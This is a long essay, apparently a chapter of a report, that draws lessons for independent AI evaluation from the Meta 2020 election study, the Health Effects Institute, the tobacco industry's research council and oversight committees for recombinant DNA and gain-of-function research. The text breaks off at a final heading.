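Facebook invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to watch the project and publish his judgement. He attended about 350 online meetings, read drafts and emails, and conducted 41 interviews. His 2023 article in *Science*, "Independence by permission", concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for future partnerships, because the academics were independent only with Meta's permission.

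Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarization. Meta let them remove or rearrange existing features but not design new ones. Meta therefore decided which remedies the study could test, even though it couldn't decide the papers' conclusions about them.

Another team had asked for data on who followed whom and believed that Meta had refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the data could have been available, since another paper in the project was using a form of it. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outsiders can easily ask the wrong question if they don't know what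 data a company keeps, which is a good reason to give evaluators a full list of it.

Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The suggestion may have been innocent, since experiments are quicker to analyse, and the academics agreed to it. But the early headlines favoured Meta, and papers that might have been less flattering came later.

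The academics had their own press team and refused to work with Meta's, but the company still publicized its own interpretation of the results. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the studies added to evidence that key features of its platforms did not "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner objected that no serious scholar had claimed they did. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) also credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence", which Wagner's article contradicts.

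Stroud and Tucker persuaded Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers were published. AI evaluators could ask for the same commitment in their contracts, because a right to publish is less useful if the company can announce its own version of the findings first.

Wagner also doubted that the payment rule would work elsewhere. These academics could use their universities' money to hire assistants and a public relations firm, but scholars at poorer institutions often can't. Requiring outsiders to cover their own costs protects them from one company's influence but favours the richest universities. The pooled foundation money behind Social Science One was a better solution to this problem.

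### The feed that changed during the experiment

A year after the first papers appeared, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticized the feed experiment in a paper titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Around the 2020 election, Meta had introduced temporary emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, some of which changed how its algorithm ranked posts. As a result, people on the ranked feed were not using Facebook's usual algorithm for part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the measures reduced the misinformation this group saw, so readers could wrongly conclude that the usual algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

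Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 1,000 posts in the ordinary ranked feed come from untrustworthy sources, and that emergency measures cut this to 40. If a chronological feed would contain 50, an experiment run during the emergency would find that ranking reduces exposure to such sources, even though it increases exposure in ordinary times.

The researchers stood by their results. They had measured the feed as Meta ran it during the election, and had cautioned that a different algorithm or period might give different results. This fairly defends the measurements, but Bagchi and colleagues were mainly concerned about how people would generalize from them. Their criticism affects the finding on attitudes less, because it remains true that the two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly over those three months. But the finding can't show how attitudes would have differed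 under Facebook's usual ranking.

AI evaluators face the same problem when a developer updates a model, its filters or its monitoring during an assessment. They need a dated record of every change and enough time to repeat the affected tests.

### A legal right to request data

After their twenty months with Facebook, King and Persily encouraged regulators to create safe harbours for research and even to require companies to share data. In 2022, the EU adopted such a requirement in Article 40 of its Digital Services Act. The requirement applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

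The article lets "vetted researchers" use data that the public can't see. To qualify, researchers must meet several conditions:

- They belong to a research organization, such as a university or a non-profit institute, and are independent of commercial interests.
- They disclose who is funding the project.
- They can protect the data, and they need the data they ask for.
- The project studies systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or the measures platforms take against those risks.
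- They will publish the results free of charge.

These conditions apply regardless of nationality, unlike the US directive that cut foreign researchers off from Anthropic's models in June 2026. But the independence condition, like the AI Act's, could exclude academics with ties to the companies.

National regulators, not the platforms, decide which researchers get vetted status. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform has its European base grants the status and sends the platform a formal request. For Meta and many other American companies, that country is Ireland. Researchers elsewhere in the EU can apply through their own country's coordinator, which makes an initial assessment, but the coordinator where the platform is based makes the final decision. Ireland, a small country, therefore has a great deal of influence over what academics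 can study.

The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data or other data that would serve the purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. A platform that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under this system, Facebook could still have raised its privacy concerns in 2018, but the regulator would have made the decision.

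Article 40 would not have solved every problem Wagner described. It gives researchers a right to data but no right to change anyone's feed, so Meta could still refuse to take part in an experiment. Researchers also need to know what data to ask for. The detailed rules should help by requiring platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, though the overview could be incomplete.

These detailed rules came into force only on 29 October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the law. By late 2026, researchers had been able to request non-public data for about a year. The 2020 election study took almost three years to produce its first papers, so it is too early to judge how much important research the new right will lead to.

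Regulators have had longer to enforce another part of Article 40, which requires platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data. Researchers apply directly to the platform and don't have to belong to a university. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers. X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, much as AI developers' terms deter researchers from testing their models.

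The EU's existing powers over AI models do not let academics request records themselves. A version of Article 40 for AI could let them request logs of internal deployment or the transcripts behind a serious incident, without giving them a model's weights. The regulator would need staff who could distinguish trade secrets from embarrassing records, and it would have to act quickly. With a delay like the twenty months at Facebook, the developer might retire the model before anyone outside could study it.

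## Industry-funded research on air pollution and tobacco

The academics in Meta's election study refused the company's money to protect their independence. Few researchers can afford to do that, and someone has to pay for oversight. For decades, industries have funded research on the harm their own products do, and two American institutions that distributed such funding ended up with opposite reputations. Regulators and companies have both relied on the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution, while the tobacco companies' research council became a standard example of corrupted science. Both institutions supported university researchers and appointed respected scientists to choose which ones to fund, so neither feature explains the difference.

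### How the Health Effects Institute works

In 1977 the US Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test whether their emissions harmed health. The companies got on badly with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which led to "dueling, defensive science" that didn't advance understanding, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a better way. The Harvard Crimson's *Cox to Direct Auto Emission Study Center* (1980) reported that, after two years of negotiations, the two sides would jointly announce Archibald Cox as leader of the new Health Effects Institute. Cox was a Harvard law professor who had investigated President Nixon as Watergate special prosecutor, so neither side could easily be accused of installing a friend. The institute lists two other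 founding directors, William Baker, who had led Bell Laboratories, and Donald Kennedy, who had led Stanford University.

The EPA typically pays half of HEI's core costs, and the vehicle industry pays the rest. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), GAO's review of the institute at Congress's request, lists 24 company sponsors, and by 2000 there were 28. If those 28 had split the industry's half equally, each would have supplied less than 2% of the total, so a single company that disliked a finding couldn't have done much damage by leaving.

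Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* sets out most of the steps that a study goes through:

1. The board of directors appoints a Research Committee and a Review Committee. Employees of sponsors can't sit on either.
2. HEI drafts a call for proposals. Sponsors may comment on the draft, but they can't apply for the money or help decide who gets it.
3. Outside experts assess the applications, the Research Committee makes its selection, and the board approves it.
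4. The Research Committee oversees the work.
5. Outside experts review the final report. The Review Committee, which MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute* says has no role in selecting or overseeing studies, then writes its own evaluation.
6. HEI publishes the researchers' report and the committee's evaluation together.

Two committees are useful because people who chose a study and supervised it for years have a stake in its success. Publishing both documents shows readers the researchers' conclusions and any doubts the reviewers had.

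Sponsors still have some influence. Their employees can comment on draft calls, join laboratory visits when they have the best expertise, review some special reports, and sit on a committee that advises on new technologies. These roles affect which questions HEI studies more than what its researchers find. The policy also doesn't cover how the directors are chosen, although they appoint everyone else. None of the 11 directors in 2025 listed a job at a sponsor, and six held or had retired from university posts.

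### Checking the Harvard and American Cancer Society studies

HEI's best-known project began with a dispute over confidential data. In 1993 a Harvard team that had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. A larger study in 1995 used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults. Among the 50 cities with suitable measurements, it found a death rate 17% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Both studies concerned fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across.

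In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted the original data so that others could check the results, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society, whose studies were being examined, then asked HEI to organize an independent reanalysis (Health Effects Institute, *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society*, 2000). They didn't choose the people who did the work.

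HEI's board appointed a nine-member expert panel to oversee the project. The panel excluded anyone affiliated with either study, but two of its members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about the evidence linking particles to deaths. A separate advisory board included experts from Mobil, the United Auto Workers union and the EPA. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel checked them for conflicts of interest on both sides, such as research meant to support a position on the new limits, close ties to the original researchers, or a part in writing the EPA's scientific review. It recommended a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

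In March 1998 everyone involved signed a memorandum on the data. Krewski's team could see all the original records on a secure computing facility set up for the purpose, but had to return or destroy its copies afterwards. The team couldn't share the records with anyone else without the original researchers' written consent, though HEI's reviewers could see the team's new datasets under confidentiality agreements. The original researchers explained their methods and could publish a response alongside the results, but took no part in the reanalysis.

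The team first audited a sample of the records, found a few errors that made no material difference, and then repeated the original calculations.

| Study | Difference in fine particles between most and least polluted city | Original relative risk of death | Reanalysed relative risk | Reanalysed risk per 10 µg/m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 18.6 µg/m³ | 1.26 | 1.28 | about 1.14 |
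| American Cancer Society | 24.5 µg/m³ | 1.17 | 1.18 | about 1.07 |

A relative risk of 1.28 means a death rate 28% higher. The last column converts both studies' results to the relative risk for an increase of 10 µg/m³. The standard model assumes that each extra microgram multiplies the death rate by the same factor, so this risk is the full relative risk raised to the power 10/d, where d is the difference in pollution between the cities in µg/m³. On that scale, the increase in the death rate in the Harvard study is about twice that in the other. The reanalysis confirmed that each team had calculated correctly, but their estimates of the effect still differed.

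Krewski's team then tested whether other analyses would change the results. Controlling for individual characteristics that the original papers had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, changed little. The link between particles and deaths weakened when the team controlled for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the Harvard study, the link shrank substantially when the team accounted for the general fall in pollution over the years, though it remained statistically significant. The team couldn't audit the American Cancer Society study's air measurements, so it built its own set from historical records and got essentially the same results.

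HEI's reviewers warned that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths. They also agreed with Krewski's team that several pollutants might be responsible. Neither side got as clear a result as it wanted, but the reanalysis removed the suspicion that the original numbers were wrong.

DieselNet reported that HEI later paid to extend the follow-up of the American Cancer Society's participants to 18 years. The political argument also continued, since people who opposed the limits because of their cost had little reason to accept a reanalysis as final. In 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the raw data from both studies. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to research whose data were not available for checking, and a court threw it out within weeks.

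The memorandum is still a good model for AI. Under similar terms, a second team could check METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack without making OpenAI's transcripts public.

### HEI's recent funding

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) no longer receives equal amounts from the EPA and industry for its air pollution work. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) describes a $25 million grant for 2015 to 2020, about $5 million a year. According to the *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025), the EPA's grants for this work fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's share of the combined funding therefore fell from 45% to 30%.

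The EPA also more than doubled its payments for HEI's separate energy research, to $5.1 million, so it still supplied over half of the institute's total income. But HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received, which left it with $5.9 million in net assets. Two more deficits of that size would use up most of them.

The outlook for public money is poor. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the EPA would close its Office of Research and Development, which had published a description of its partnership with HEI. *The President's 2027 Budget* proposes to cut the EPA's funding by 52%. It isn't clear how either would affect HEI. If industry ends up paying most of the core costs, the rules on committees will matter more, because the threat of withdrawing money will be more serious. HEI's other supporters already include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, which have a history of publishing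 claims about climate change that contradicted what they knew.

### The tobacco companies' research council

In December 1953, soon after scientists reported that cigarette tar caused skin tumours in mice, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The following month they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee through advertisements in more than 400 newspapers. They promised that a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would lead the research and that scientists with no interest in the cigarette business would advise it. In 1964 the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research.

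The companies kept part of this promise. The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known geneticist who had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Academics on a scientific advisory board assessed grant applications. Over four decades the council spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and its grants led to thousands of papers, many of them sound. *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) surveyed the grant-holders and found that nearly all who replied believed that smoking causes serious and often fatal disease.

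The companies benefited from the choice of subjects. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) uses internal documents to show that Hill & Knowlton saw research as a way to keep a scientific controversy alive. Clarence Little believed that heredity largely explained cancer, and the council spent much of its money on the basic biology of disease rather than direct studies of smoking. Whenever new evidence linked cigarettes to cancer, the companies could point to their research programme and say that more work was needed. Honest papers on cancer genetics served this purpose, probably better than dishonest ones would have.

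*Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (Bero, Barnes and colleagues, 1995) used leaked documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to show that company lawyers bypassed the scientific advisory board and chose some "special projects" themselves, partly for their value in lawsuits. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had committed civil racketeering by deceiving the public about smoking for decades, and that the council had been part of the scheme. An appeals court upheld the main findings against the companies in 2009.

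The Council for Tobacco Research had more power over researchers under contract than over those with grants. In the early 1970s Freddy Homburger, who worked under contract, found that smoke caused laryngeal cancer in hamsters. By his account, a council official and an industry lawyer pressed him not to call it cancer. The council closed after the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with the American states.

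### Bias in results and bias in questions

Homburger's experience is an example of pressure on results. The best measurements of this kind of bias come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined evidence from 75 papers. Drug and device studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would report favourable results and 67 would reach favourable conclusions. There was too little evidence on harmful side effects to show whether the two groups differed.

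The industry studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment), so poor technique didn't seem to explain the gap. A company can still skew the results of well-run trials by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by not publishing the failures. Some of the gap may also have an innocent explanation, since a company has good reason to pay for large trials only when it expects the drug to work.

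Anyone with the data can look for bias in a study's results, as Krewski's team did, but bias in the choice of questions doesn't show up in any single study. Suppose a funder receives 100 good proposals, of which 20 test whether its product causes a disease and 80 study other causes. It funds 40 proposals, all on other causes. A reanalysis of the 40 resulting papers might find no errors, even though none of them tested the product. To detect this bias, an outsider would need to see the rejected proposals, which funders rarely publish.

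In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 studies on the subject. They found that companies tend to favour research on products they can sell, and that some industries have funded research to draw attention away from the harm their products do. This evidence is less precise than Cochrane's because it is hard to count studies that never happened.

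### Company money for AI academics

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla applied the tobacco comparison to AI in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They looked for company funding in the careers of professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the AI professors whose funding they could determine, 58% had received money from a large technology company. This figure counts student fellowships from years earlier as well as current grants, and it covers only famous departments. It is evidence that such ties were common there, but not that they changed anyone's findings.

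*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025) examined papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that the industry-funded share rose several-fold between 2015 and 2020. In March 2025, OpenAI alone promised $50 million in grants, computing funds and API access to 15 research institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. That is almost four times the annual income of the Health Effects Institute (HEI).

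No one has yet produced a Cochrane-style estimate of how industry funding affects findings about AI safety. The tobacco case suggests looking first at which research topics companies fund. A company that gives credits for research on how AI can help biologists, but far fewer for research on how its models fail, influences the research agenda even if it never reads a draft.

Some AI funding already looks more like HEI's. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that combines public money with contributions from charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. A company that contributes to a pooled fund has less influence over each grant than one that awards its own grants, provided its staff take no part in choosing the recipients.

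### The rules that made the difference

The two institutions can be compared on the same points as the AI arrangements.

| Question | Health Effects Institute | Tobacco research council |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the researchers? | A committee that excludes sponsors' employees | An academic board for grants; company lawyers for some special projects |
| Who paid? | The EPA and vehicle makers, typically half each | The tobacco companies |
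| What could researchers see? | In the reanalysis, all the original data | Their own results, but little of the companies' internal research |
| Who could hold back findings? | HEI publishes its studies with an independent evaluation | Grant-holders could publish; the council had more control over contract work |
| What followed? | The reanalysis supported the EPA's limits, though political disputes continued | The companies used the research to prolong doubt, and a court found them liable |

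HEI's most important protection is probably that half of its money comes from the EPA. The EPA wanted answers about the harm from exhaust, so a programme that avoided the subject would have lost its largest funder. The tobacco council had an independent scientific board, but that wasn't enough, and it had no funder who wanted to know whether cigarettes caused cancer.

HEI also has no known equivalent of the lawyers' special projects. If sponsors can pay for favoured work outside the normal selection process and still use the institution's name, the board's independence protects only part of the programme. This would be a reason not to let an AI developer add its own projects to a shared fund. HEI's second committee and its published evaluations offer further protection, mainly against bias in results.

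### Where the comparison with AI is weak

HEI's rules deal with money, but AI evaluators also need access to models. Krewski's team got its data from Harvard and the American Cancer Society, which both wanted their work checked. An AI fund set up exactly like HEI could choose excellent researchers, but every developer could still refuse to let them examine an unreleased model.

Research on health effects also differs from inspection. Volkswagen's American arm is one of HEI's sponsors, but a team at West Virginia University helped expose the company's cheating by measuring its cars' excess emissions on the road. That team could test ordinary cars. HEI mostly studies pollutants that every manufacturer's vehicles produce, so an unwelcome result seldom singles out one sponsor. An AI evaluator's report often concerns one company's model, which gives that company more reason to stop paying after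 an unwelcome result.

Time is another difficulty. Harvard wrote to HEI in April 1997, and the reanalysis appeared in July 2000. The 16 years of data on deaths stayed the same during the reanalysis, but an AI developer would have replaced its model several times in those three years. HEI's procedure could suit questions that don't need a quick answer, such as whether a training method tends to produce deception, but it would be far too slow for a decision about next month's release.

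The tobacco comparison can be unfair to AI developers. By 1954 cigarettes were an old product with growing evidence against them, and the companies mainly wanted to deny the harm. Several AI developers publicly warn that their technology could be catastrophic, and they fund research on that danger. But a company can be candid about distant risks and still prefer that nobody study a fault in a product it currently sells, so someone outside the company still needs to choose some of the research questions.

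## Oversight committees for recombinant DNA research

Funding rules can stop a sponsor from influencing the choice of examiners, but they don't supply qualified examiners. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most recombinant DNA research, had to recruit its overseers from the profession that wanted to do the experiments. It relied on committees of scientists and gradually added outsiders to them.

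### How biologists stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from a monkey virus called SV40 to bacterial genes. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. After one of Berg's students discussed the plan at a summer workshop, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, because he feared that the virus's genes could end up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued its first rules for recombinant DNA research, tells the story as a participant in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

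Scientists at a 1973 conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The academy appointed a panel under Berg, which published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in July 1974. The panel asked researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that the moratorium was "universally observed". This is hard to verify because nobody inspected laboratories.

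About 150 scientists and a few lawyers met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume the paused recombinant DNA experiments. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports Berg's observation that scientists there acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. One participant warned that doing nothing would bring a public backlash and government interference, which gave the scientists a reason besides safety to agree on rules. On the last day they agreed to restart most of the work under strict precautions.

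### Matching containment to risk

The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) officially recorded the scientists' agreement that each experiment would need precautions in proportion to its estimated risk. NIH turned this principle into detailed guidelines, which it issued in June 1976.

The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory following good safety practices, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive if they escaped. It had three levels for E. coli, the usual host. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain. EK2 required tests showing that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required tests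 in animals and other environments to confirm this.

The guidelines required researchers who inserted random fragments of adult monkey DNA into E. coli to use either P4 with EK2 bacteria or P3 with EK3 bacteria. For mouse DNA, P3 with EK2 was enough, because it was less likely to carry a virus that could infect people. Most plant DNA needed only P2 and EK1.

Weakened bacteria alone would not have been enough. A small flask can hold 10 billion cells, so if one in 100 million survived a spill, about 100 would remain.

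These levels were based on educated guesses. Recombinant DNA had not harmed anyone, and *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes the risk behind the Asilomar report's recommendations as "perceived" and "hypothetical".

### The national committee and the local ones

NIH set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, at the Berg panel's request. The committee drafted the guidelines, proposed changes to them and reviewed the most unusual experiments. The NIH director made the final decisions. Universities and other research institutions formed their own committees, now called institutional biosafety committees, to review everyday work.

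| Question | National advisory committee | Local biosafety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members? | The federal government | The institution doing the research |
| Who paid? | NIH | The institution |
| What could members see? | Proposed rule changes and plans for the riskiest experiments | Plans for each experiment that needed review, and the laboratories |
| Who could hold back findings? | Sessions were open, except when members discussed companies' secrets | The institution could close meetings, but had to release minutes on request |
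| What power did it have? | To advise the NIH director | To approve or refuse experiments |

At first the system was largely closed to outsiders. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes complaints that the public had too little say in the first guidelines. NIH published a draft study of the guidelines' environmental impact in September 1976, more than two months after issuing the guidelines, and took comments on the draft until 18 October (NIH, 1976).

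A revision of the rules in December 1978 gave outsiders a larger role in both national and local oversight. NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the national committee met, and the committee had to discuss the proposal and the public's comments in open session. A week after the new rules took effect, the government added 14 members to the national committee, six of whom were not biologists. Local committees needed at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution to represent the community. These outside members were a modest share of the committee, and the institution still chose them.

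Some communities acted without waiting for NIH. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments while a board of residents, none of them molecular biologists, studied the issue. After months of hearings, the board supported the research with extra conditions, and the city wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. The Cambridge board is good evidence that lay people can judge a technical risk if they have enough time and can question experts on both sides.

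NIH enforced its rules mainly through funding. Cook-Deegan's paper on research moratoria describes several early tests of this system. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene with a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his federal grants after he put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. This was a severe penalty for an academic, but NIH could not use it against researchers who had never needed a grant.

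### What companies agreed to show

The 1976 guidelines were binding only on research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon imposed them on the scientists they funded, but a company spending its own money could ignore them. Congress considered several bills to close this gap. Two cleared committees in 1977 and 1978 but never reached a vote in either chamber. A 1980 bill would have required anyone not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their genetic engineering work, but Congress took no action on it.

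Companies objected that the government could not keep their secrets. In *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, Whale (1977) warned that rivals could learn of a company's plans through its licence applications, registered research plans and federal inspections. AI developers today object to evaluators on much the same grounds.

NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme in which they could register a biosafety committee and ask NIH to review their projects. The national committee would discuss commercial secrets in closed session. A company that was unsure whether a document would become public could lend it to NIH for a ruling and withdraw it if it disagreed with the ruling. The guidelines still had a section on voluntary compliance when the government reprinted them in the Federal Register (1994).

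According to Johnson, most industries decided to comply. Companies had good reasons to, since NIH's approval could reassure neighbours and investors and weaken the case for a law. But it is hard to know how many "most" meant, because no one had to register and NIH could count only the companies that came forward. NIH also had no grants to withdraw from a company that promised to follow the rules and then broke them. The 1980 bill would have created a mandatory list of companies doing the research, which would at least have shown how much work the scheme was missing.

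Later versions of the guidelines applied to some companies indirectly. The Biotechnology Industry Organization's *Recombinant DNA Research, Proposed Actions Under the NIH Guidelines* explains that they covered gene therapy experiments conducted at an institution with NIH money for recombinant DNA research, or by a company collaborating with such an institution. A small company that needed a university hospital to treat its patients therefore had to accept NIH's rules, while a company with its own laboratories and no such partner did not.

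Companies could also look for a more convenient overseer. In the 1980s, while the national committee was considering an experiment proposed by Agracetus, the company also submitted it to the Department of Agriculture, hoping for quicker approval. The Scientist's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* describes how new techniques and other agencies' rules were by then making the committee's original purpose outdated.

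### How the rules loosened

NIH loosened the rules as scientists learned more about the risks. In one important experiment, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into E. coli and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment needed for some experiments with E. coli K-12, the weak laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies. In July 1981, after a letter from representatives of the local committees, it exempted work with that strain altogether.

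In 1981, David Baltimore, who had helped write the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code without penalties. The national committee considered several versions over the next ten months, then voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The vote suggests that a committee with many scientists on it can resist scientists who want fewer restrictions, though the restrictions were already much lighter by then.

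The system probably delayed research by no more than two or three years. No known epidemic came from a recombinant organism under the strict rules or after NIH relaxed them, so the record is not enough to show that the committees prevented one. The committees gave researchers time to test their guesses about the risks, and a way to change the rules in public when those guesses turned out to be too pessimistic.

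The national committee later began reviewing experiments that put genes into people. A notice in the Federal Register (1996) proposed to end its power to approve individual experiments and to cut its membership from 25 to 15. NIH went ahead the following year, leaving approval to the Food and Drug Administration. In 2019, NIH replaced the committee with one that discusses emerging technologies in general.

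The local committees survived, but registration with NIH evidently didn't guarantee that a committee was working. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked nearly 400 of them for their minutes. It reported that some seldom or never met and that others would not release their minutes. The group was not neutral, and an unanswered request doesn't prove that a committee was idle. But NIH had required institutions to release minutes since 1978, so an outsider should not have had to struggle to get them.

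NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, presents a draft policy that would cover dangerous microbes and toxins as well as modified organisms. A comparison by NIH (2026) lists the main changes for local committees:

- Institutions would have to keep a current list of committee members on their websites and write minutes on a standard form.
- They would have to post every incident report online, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH. At present the public can get the reports sent to NIH through freedom of information requests.
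- One member or a small group could approve certain low-risk experiments for the whole committee, which NIH currently forbids.

Publishing incidents would make an idle committee easier to spot. Delegated approval would save time, but outside members might never see much of the research. The draft policy would apply to all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that others fund. NIH also asks how it might encourage everyone else to comply voluntarily, a question it first faced half a century ago. Comments closed on 19 October, and the old guidelines remain in force until NIH publishes a final policy.

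### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The most serious recent dispute concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities. It began in 2011, when two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters say such work helps scientists recognize dangerous mutations in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic.

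The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, takes the critics' side. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work with a substantial risk of making a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be severe. Research that might only potentially do so can still get federal money, but only after three reviews:

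1. The lead scientist decides whether the proposal falls within the definition and states this in writing.
2. A committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five qualified members and no conflicts of interest, helps to assess the risks and benefits.
3. A single national review body makes a recommendation to the funding agency. Its members' names are public, and it must publish an annual report.

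The first step relies on the people who, by Berg's account of Asilomar, were worst at seeing the risk. To compensate, the national body may audit up to 25% of the proposals declared to have no such risk. If it audited 25% at random, it would have a 25% chance of examining any given wrong declaration and a 76% chance of examining at least one of five (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76). A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy encourages but, unlike the recombinant DNA guidelines, doesn't require institutions to put local community members on their committees.

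In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticized this work, welcomes the broad definition because no list could anticipate every dangerous experiment. Other specialists, quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), said that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy doesn't ban the development of essential vaccines and treatments, which partly addresses their concern. But the line between "substantial risk" and "could potentially" is vague, and a scientist who could lose funding for five years may abandon useful work that falls well short of that line.

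Privately funded research remains the largest gap in oversight. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report privately funded work of this kind once a year. Those with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government concedes that stopping all such research would take a new law. On 17 November, Jones Day (2026), a law firm, still described this as a matter for a working group to explore. The national review body was due by 18 October and guidance for institutions by 17 November, though it isn't clear whether either arrived on time. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. Existing suspensions of federally funded research that might qualify continue until agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews are in place.

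The policy generally does not restrict purely computational biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy has a government group monitor the use of AI in the field instead of barring funds for it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

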